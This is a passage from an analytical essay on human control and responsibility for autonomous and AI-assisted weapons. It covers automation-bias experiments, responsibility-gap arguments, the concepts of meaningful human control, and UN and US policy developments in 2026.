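| Children | 190 | 5.7% |
| Other civilians | 534 | 16.0% |
| Everyone else | 2,565 | 76.7% |

The last row shows that outsiders could not say who most of the dead were, which makes it difficult to accept officials' assurances that drones could distinguish terrorists from civilians better than any earlier weapon. The count does not show that most of the dead were civilians, because the unidentified people may have included many fighters.

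Suchman's distinction is sound, but she goes further and says that automating the analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" these problems. The strikes in Pakistan took place before Maven, so they aren't evidence of what image recognition adds. She also cites Jon Lindsay, who served with a special operations task force in Iraq and found that its targeting process kept confirming the unit's existing view of the enemy. Software trained on such a unit's files would probably learn this serious fault. But the fault arose largely without such software, so leaving the software out would not fix it. Software might improve some identifications, for instance by recognising an ambulance that a tired analyst had taken for a van. Precise weapons also reduce harm to people near a correctly identified target.

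### Agency across many people and systems

Debates about control usually focus on the person who approves an attack, which Bode thinks is too narrow because other people have by then chosen the data, the labels and the settings. She prefers to speak of agency, which she describes as distributed between people and machines, arising from how they interact rather than belonging to either separately. A program lets analysts search more data than they could ever read, but it also limits what they are likely to notice.

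Several such interactions happen at once in different places, and one system's output may be another's input. This can mislead people even when each of them does their job properly. Suppose one program ranks a truck highly because a suspect's phone is inside it, while another flags the phone's owner as a suspect because he rides in a highly ranked truck. An officer who sees both results may think each independently confirms the other, and neither the phone analyst nor the video analyst can correct her.

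Bode draws a spectrum from human agency to machine agency and suggests that armed forces place their own practices on it to see which way the balance is moving. They might, for example, accept more machine agency in sorting data than in nominating targets. But if agency arises from interaction between people and machines and belongs to neither, it is unclear what a human or machine share of it would mean. Bode herself says that a program's design reflects the choices of the people who made it. An apparent shift towards the machine may therefore be largely a shift from the officer who approves the target to engineers and data labellers. It would be more useful to list who made each choice, when, and what they knew at the time.

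Bode also expects people to defer to the software, particularly under stress. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. Unlike the distribution of agency, it can be measured in an experiment.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, means rejecting a system's advice even when it is known to be good.

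In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a preprint of an article published the next year, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants practised on five pictures, with feedback, then saw ten more for 10 or 7 seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. After most answers, they received advice and could change their minds. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right.

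People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, people who knew least about AI switched in an estimated 20 per cent of rounds, those who knew a little more in 25 per cent, and those who knew most in 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know.

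Changing an answer does not by itself show automation bias, because the advice was often right. The participants also had good reason to want help. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, and guessing at random would have given 2.5. The top of the curve is uncertain because only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

### Reversing a decision to kill

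*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a more disturbing task. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could mean killing children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

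| | University sample (135 people) | Online sample (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about killing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent with a machine that displayed its answers in a text box. They were more reluctant to change an identification from civilian to enemy than the reverse.

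Giving way was more reasonable than it sounds, because nobody had told the participants that the advice was random. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time should switch whenever she disagrees with an adviser who is right more often than that. She also could not easily have discovered that the robot was guessing. It disagreed with her in about 6 rounds out of 12, and a robot that was right 80 per cent of the time would have disagreed in 4 or 5, if its mistakes were independent of hers. The experiments do show that people credited the robot with skill without any evidence of it. The online participants rated it as better at the task than themselves, even though it had told them that it could be wrong.

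Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble military target identification. It tests memory for symbols, but a targeting officer can usually look at the picture again.

### Cadets

Studies of serving officers are scarce, but two recent ones used American cadets. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. The estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores.

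Cadets also paid more attention than the young civilians to how well an adviser had been tested. They changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the results, though they say they can't prove it. The civilians answered in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and came from nine countries. West Point also selects its students, so the cadets might have done better even before any military education.

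The figures for rejecting correct advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected it in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and they conclude that both groups were equally averse to algorithms. They say they included only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and AI advice was given in 44 per cent of rounds, which makes about 519 trials with AI advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with the first answer. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer, received the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

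*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 62 cadets worked for three months in a command simulation with an adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About half of the cadets moved towards that option, 49 per cent with the robot and 48 per cent with the person. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had moved changed their answer again, 16 of them returning to their original answer.

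Few cadets wrote that they were simply obeying, and several wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. Advice can evidently influence people who say they distrust its source. But every cadet received advice, so there is no way to know how many would have changed their answers if asked again without it. The dilemma was also about values, whereas a targeting officer usually has to decide first whether the facts are right.

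### What the samples leave out

None of these participants chose targets for a living, and software could affect a trained officer's judgement less or more than it affected theirs. An officer may know the district, and she can ask for another picture or call a colleague. She may also be ten hours into a shift, with a commander waiting for more targets.

The officer will also have used the same system for months, and it will usually have been right. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An experiment with ten or twelve rounds and frequent wrong advice cannot reproduce the habit that forms when an officer has checked 300 recommendations and found nothing wrong. In war, she may not learn of the system's mistakes if nobody visits the site after an attack.

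Kahn and colleagues point out that if senior officers write procedures instructing staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those officers and not with a bias in the staff. An experiment on individuals would not detect a fault in the procedures.

Armed forces could measure much of the effect on human judgement themselves. Airports test their security staff by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage. An army could add known mistakes to the list of proposed targets during an exercise, then count how many its officers approve when given 20 seconds, seven minutes or an hour.

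## Who controls, and who answers for, what people and machines do together in war?

An army can plant mistakes in an exercise to see how carefully an officer checks. If she approves a real mistake in war, the wrong people may die, and their relatives, a court or a parliament may ask who is to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody would be to blame for what a learning machine did, because nobody could have predicted it. He called this the responsibility gap.

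### Killing with nobody to blame

Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument of this kind about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, flown by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. Nothing on board has malfunctioned. The aircraft has a reason for bombing them, for instance that guarding prisoners would cost too much. In outline, he argues:

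1. An army may wage war only if somebody can justly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The candidates here are the programmers, the officer who sent the aircraft, and the aircraft itself.
3. The programmers are not responsible, because an autonomous machine makes choices that they neither intended nor could predict, and they may have warned its users about this.
4. The officer is not responsible, because her orders did not determine which targets it chose.
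5. The aircraft is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
6. Nobody is responsible, so armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect for the enemy. He thinks an army owes it to the people it kills that somebody at least accepts responsibility for their deaths. This requirement is probably too strong as stated. A shell with a hidden flaw can hit a farmhouse even if its makers and the gun crew did everything right, yet few people conclude that artillery is unethical. Sparrow could answer that such flaws are rare, whereas autonomous weapons would routinely cause deaths for which nobody is responsible.

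Steps 3 and 4 depend on machine autonomy. Sparrow compares programmers to parents, who no longer answer for their children once the children have grown up. The comparison works if the machine has aims and reasons of its own, as the aircraft in his story does. The radar-hunting munition has none, and a commander who sends it into a valley to destroy radars can't excuse herself by saying that it chose to destroy them. Working unattended is therefore not enough to make step 4 true.

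Sparrow also compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too freely for their officers to control them fully but are too young to be blamed. This comparison tends to weaken his argument, since most people think arming a child makes an officer more to blame.

Matthias's version requires only that the machine be unpredictable, so it covers more real machines. But an officer who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon is reckless, and people can blame her for that. The gap then shrinks to cases where everyone tested the weapon well and used it carefully, but it still did something terrible that nobody had reason to expect. Those cases look much like that of the flawed shell.

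Criminal law leaves a wider gap. A war crimes conviction usually requires intent or knowledge, so a careless engineer or officer may deserve blame without being guilty of a war crime. This gap existed before the debate over autonomous weapons. No American stood trial for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, though in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a law of "war torts", under which states would have to pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime. This would give victims' families a claim, but it would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to be held responsible for the deaths.

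### Responsibility by agreement

Merel Noorman and Deborah Johnson replied to such arguments in *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots* (2014). They think people in this debate borrow the word "autonomy" from talk about persons and then treat the robot as a black box. The engineers who build it mean something more specific, such as which tasks it will perform unaided and how far its behaviour may vary. Noorman and Johnson argue that designers, commanders and operators negotiate both the machine's autonomy and their own responsibilities, and that they need not leave anyone unaccountable when robots become more capable.

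For the munition, the manufacturer might guarantee a maximum rate of false matches from the signal library. A procurement office might answer for testing that rate, the commander for the search area, and the crew for the time of launch. If none of them will answer for what happens near an airport, they can agree not to use the weapon there.

The account describes well how organisations assign responsibility, but Sparrow was asking whether anyone deserves it. A powerful manufacturer could negotiate a contract that puts every risk on the user, and the people under the munition's flight path have no part in that negotiation. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have suggested that a senior officer could volunteer in advance to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does. An army could arrange that, and the public would have someone to punish, but volunteering would not make an officer with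 no influence over the weapon morally responsible for what it did.

### Extending a person's will

To show that somebody deserves responsibility, one has to show that they had control. Wood (2026) tries to do this in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, which is separate from his dog-handler proposal. He defends weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. Following Sean Welsh, he distinguishes a "firing loop", in which the weapon carries out rules, from a "policy loop", in which people set them. He thinks control over the policy loop is enough.

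His main example is a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground, but can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. A soldier who understands this can keep the weapon away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are asleep and enemy tanks are still out. She can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, and turn off the vibration sensor where soft ground would make it useless. If she wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and the weapon does so, it has extended her will. If it hits a bulldozer despite her precautions, she still answers for the attack because she knowingly took that risk, just as a soldier answers for throwing a grenade into an occupied building.

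Wood's argument refutes Sparrow's step 4 for weapons that people understand well. He assumes users act in good faith and excludes machines that keep learning in the field. But he says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is only using it negligently. That claim seems to conflict with his requirement that users know a system well enough to foresee its effects. If firing blindly counts as meaningful control, requiring such control will rule out very little.

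He also usually writes about one soldier with one intention. With the munition, the commander wants to open a route for aircraft, while the engineers who compiled the library wanted to include as many radar types as possible. An attack on an obsolete radar that no longer threatens anyone might fit the engineers' purpose but not the commander's.

Wood worries more about decision-support software, and calls deferring to it "will-offloading." An officer who reads the recommendation first may never form her own view, even though she makes every formal decision. He acknowledges that someone also sets this software's parameters, but thinks its users differ from people who launch a weapon, because people launching a weapon must think through the whole attack beforehand. Often they do, but a commander could also accept software's recommendation of the valley after 20 seconds, and the munition would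 then carry out a decision that she hardly made.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 Elish, the anthropologist who studied drone crews, used the term *moral crumple zone* for the way the nearest human operator may absorb the blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which much of the public discussion focused on the operators' mistakes.

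A fatal accident in Arizona shows how blame can be divided. In March 2018, Uber's self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The safety driver was watching a programme on her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was not simply a scapegoat, because she did something wrong, but her employer had designed her job, and it was the one Bainbridge had described in 1983, watching a machine that almost never required intervention.

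An officer who spends 20 seconds on each proposed target could be blamed for a mistaken attack. The record will show that she approved it, but perhaps not how many proposals she had been given or what information was missing from her screen. To judge whether she deserves the blame, an investigator would need to know whether she had the time and information to notice the mistake, and whether she could have refused without harming her career.

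Armed forces do not always let operators take the blame, however. The US Navy punished nobody for shooting down Flight 655, and in 1990 it decorated the captain of the *Vincennes* for his service in command of the ship. When the dead are foreigners and an armed force investigates itself, it may blame nobody. Elish's concept fits best where an organisation faces public pressure to name a culprit and can do so with little harm to itself.

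Operators may also blame themselves. The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "agent-regret" for what a lorry driver feels after running over a child through no fault of his own. A bystander would not feel it, and people would think less of the driver if he didn't. Operators who work in a team with a machine could bear this moral burden more often, because they take part in many killings but shape few of them. Telling an operator that the software chose the target may be little comfort, and if she accepts it as an excuse, she may check the next target less carefully.

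### What "meaningful" was meant to add

Campaigners wanted to prevent such situations by requiring more than a nominal human role. Wood credits the term "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36, which in 2013 called on the UK government to make such control "over individual attacks" the centre of efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. The phrase spread quickly, partly because the word "meaningful" makes it hard to oppose. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven still found no detailed theory of what such control required.

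The words "individual attacks" cause difficulties. If a person must approve each attack, ships can't use automatic guns against incoming missiles, and a shell that scatters bomblets could break the rule every time a bomblet lands. Wood therefore calls some versions of the demand a ban in disguise. The charge is a little unfair to Human Rights Watch, which has said openly that only a ban can guarantee such control. But he is right that a rule for every weapon should not be based on an example most people have in mind, such as a drone hunting a person.

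The UN group of experts on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suspects some states had come to see the older phrase as too political. The group's 2025 draft keeps much of the older phrase's meaning, since it would require a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use.

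### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018. *Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, including plain facts such as whether an object is a tank. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

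One can test tracking by changing a fact that ought to matter and asking whether the outcome would change too. For the munition, a few such changes after launch might work out as follows:

| What changes after launch | Without a data link | With a link and an attentive operator |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy switches the radar off | The munition goes on searching | The munition goes on searching |
| The enemy moves the radar next to a hospital | It attacks | She can abort if the video shows the hospital |
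| Friendly troops capture the radar and leave it on | It attacks | She can abort if headquarters tells her |
| The two sides agree a ceasefire | It attacks | She can abort if the order reaches her in time |

Without the link, the munition responds to only one of the four reasons for not attacking. With the link, it can respond to the other three only if information about them reaches the operator, so the condition applies to the radio and the headquarters as well as to the aircraft.

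Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail this condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires and are not flexible enough to respond to a changing situation. Wood objects that no law requires a weapon to respond to reasons. A grenade doesn't respond to reasons. Neither does a thermostat that keeps an office cool on the day a colleague with a medical condition visits, yet its owner controls it and has just forgotten about the colleague.

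The objection succeeds against a condition that applies only to the device. But the person throwing a grenade can respond to reasons until she lets go, and little can change in the few seconds before it explodes, whereas the munition may fly for hours. Suppose that in any ten minutes there is a 1 per cent chance of something happening in the valley that ought to stop the attack. During a 20-minute flight the chance is about 2 per cent. During a six-hour flight it is about 30 per cent, since 1 − 0.99<sup>36</sup> is roughly 0.30. A commander can therefore make up for much of the munition's insensitivity by limiting how long it searches, as Wood also recommends.

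The munition can fail the tracing condition even if it works perfectly. Suppose one entry in the signal library also matches a type of weather radar. The engineers who compiled the library know this, and the commander knows that a civilian airport at the end of the valley has a weather radar. If neither tells the other, no single person understands what the launch may do, though the necessary knowledge exists within the organisation. A line about the match in the commander's briefing would solve the problem without any change to the weapon.

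Tracing also shows where a real responsibility gap might open. If a learning program had produced the library and nobody knew which other signals it matched, the briefing could not list them, though somebody would still have decided to use a library that nobody understood.

### Whose control, over what?

Both conditions assume that human reasons exist before the machine responds to them. Hälterlein and Weber (2024) argue in *"Meaningful Human Control" and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages* that the whole demand for human control rests on a similar mistake, because its supporters imagine autonomous people who can keep control of a machine separate from them. Drawing on feminist science and technology studies, they describe weapons with learning software as assemblages in which people and machines constantly adjust to each other and act only together.

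For example, a pilot in the planned Future Combat Air System might spend months seeing which aircraft the software marks as threats, and come to notice the features it marks and overlook others. If engineers then retrain the software on her approvals, it will learn from judgements it helped to form. Asking her to judge its next recommendation for herself would then be a weaker safeguard than it appears.

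Hälterlein and Weber examine a screenshot from the project's Ethical AI Demonstrator and find that people tend to follow the system's recommendations, that they can't trace how it reached them, and that giving a person more responsibility makes the weapon less effective. They conclude that neither effective control nor the attribution of responsibility seems feasible "without forgoing the acceleration benefits of automation". But control might be feasible if armed forces gave up some of that speed, which many supporters of meaningful human control are asking them to do.

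Even when people and machines adjust to each other, it is possible to tell them apart. For example, a log can record that the software marked an aircraft at 14.03 and that the pilot approved the attack four seconds later. The software may have influenced her judgement, but so did her instructors, and nobody holds them responsible in her place.

Lawyers can defend a line between person and machine without claiming that it reflects a fundamental difference between them. Many countries set the voting age at 18 because officials need a rule they can apply, even though people change little on that birthday. A court likewise has to establish who had the authority to stop an attack and what that person knew. Relational accounts of agency don't rule out such a line, and Suchman and Weber call for one themselves.

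Investigators should be able to check whether a state has followed a rule. A limit of 30 minutes and five kilometres is easier to check than a requirement that human control be "meaningful". But a state can satisfy a precise rule and still defeat its purpose, for instance by giving every operator an abort button with only three seconds to press it. Traffic law addresses a similar problem by combining a speed limit with an offence of careless driving. Rules on autonomous weapons could combine fixed limits on time, area and type of target with a broader duty to give operators a real chance to intervene.

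### Norms made by practice

Armed forces may settle how much human control is acceptable before lawyers do. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in 2018 that research on international norms concentrates too much on treaties and public debate, because states also create standards of what is appropriate by developing, testing and using weapons. The main example is the shrinking role of air defence crews, which Bode later studied with Tom Watts.

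Practice can also limit how autonomously a weapon is used. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can reportedly carry out a whole mission with an operator only supervising. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator made the final decision on each target. If many armies worked this way for years, using a drone that attacked without an operator's approval might come to seem irresponsible, even in countries that had signed no treaty on such weapons.

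For Bode and Huelss, a norm is what states treat as appropriate, which may be quite different from what is right. They are warning diplomats more than arguing against them. A vague standard makes it easier for practice to shape the norm by filling in what the standard leaves out. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the standard in US policy, "appropriate levels of human judgment", was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation.

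### Geneva, November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's objections about procedure also led to the cancellation of several formal meetings.

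On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The group of experts will recommend its legal status, so a binding protocol remains possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement, while campaigners said the mandate had been watered down.

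Both descriptions are reasonable. The parties have moved from discussion to drafting, but the states with most reason to resist a strict text can still veto it in 2028. Supporters of a treaty could instead turn to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. The International Committee of the Red Cross points out that, the month before, 163 states in an Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A treaty negotiated in the Assembly could proceed without the main military powers, though it would not bind them.

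The Red Cross has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restricting the rest. The radar-hunting munition attacks equipment, so the second prohibition would not cover it, even though its warhead may kill the radar's crew. Whether the first would cover it depends on how negotiators define "unpredictable". The crew that launches it can predict what kind of target it will hit but not which one. If negotiators required the specific target to be predictable, they would prohibit a weapon that has been in service since the 1990s.

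### Control by whom in Washington?

American policy was also changing in 2026, much of it out of public view. No update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons had appeared in the news by early December, and the 2023 version left a difficult case unresolved. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, and whether the commander who approved an attack on the formation would answer for an unlawful strike on one of them.

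The unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April goes further than the directive. NDTV quotes it as saying that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also says that relying on AI alone would create serious moral and legal dilemmas and require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply those guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

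Meanwhile, a contract dispute partly decided who may set limits. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted an assurance that the armed forces would not use it in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use it in any way it considered lawful. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company sued after President Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude and Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that Trump's June memorandum then directed agencies to end contracts with companies whose pattern of conduct conflicts with its policies. Officials can fairly say that nobody elected Anthropic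 to decide how the country fights, though the unpublished doctrine also lacked approval from anyone outside the executive.

In *Il/legal War*, a chapter in the 2025 volume edited by Bareis and Bächle, Suchman calls for extending meaningful human control beyond military operations to democratic governance. The events of 2026 show why this matters. A crew could meet every condition on tracking, tracing and time for deliberation while fighting a war that no legislature had authorised. In Welsh's terms, a legislature works on the outermost part of the policy loop when it decides which weapons to buy and which wars to fight.

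Wider control can't replace the narrower kind, because a vote in Congress doesn't give a munition the information that there is a hospital beside the radar. Democracies have also voted for unjust wars. Still, legislators can set limits that no operator could, and they can demand the records an operator would need to show how little control she had.

Congress will have a chance to do some of this with Autonomous Warfare Command, the planned headquarters for the military's drone efforts. Vincent reports that the Pentagon intends to name its first commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working in an initial form by 1 October. Without legislation, according to the memo setting those dates, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president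 can create the command under existing law, but the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need an act of Congress, and the Senate has to confirm a four-star commander. Senators could use the confirmation hearing to ask the nominee how long a weapon may search without supervision and who will answer for what it hits.
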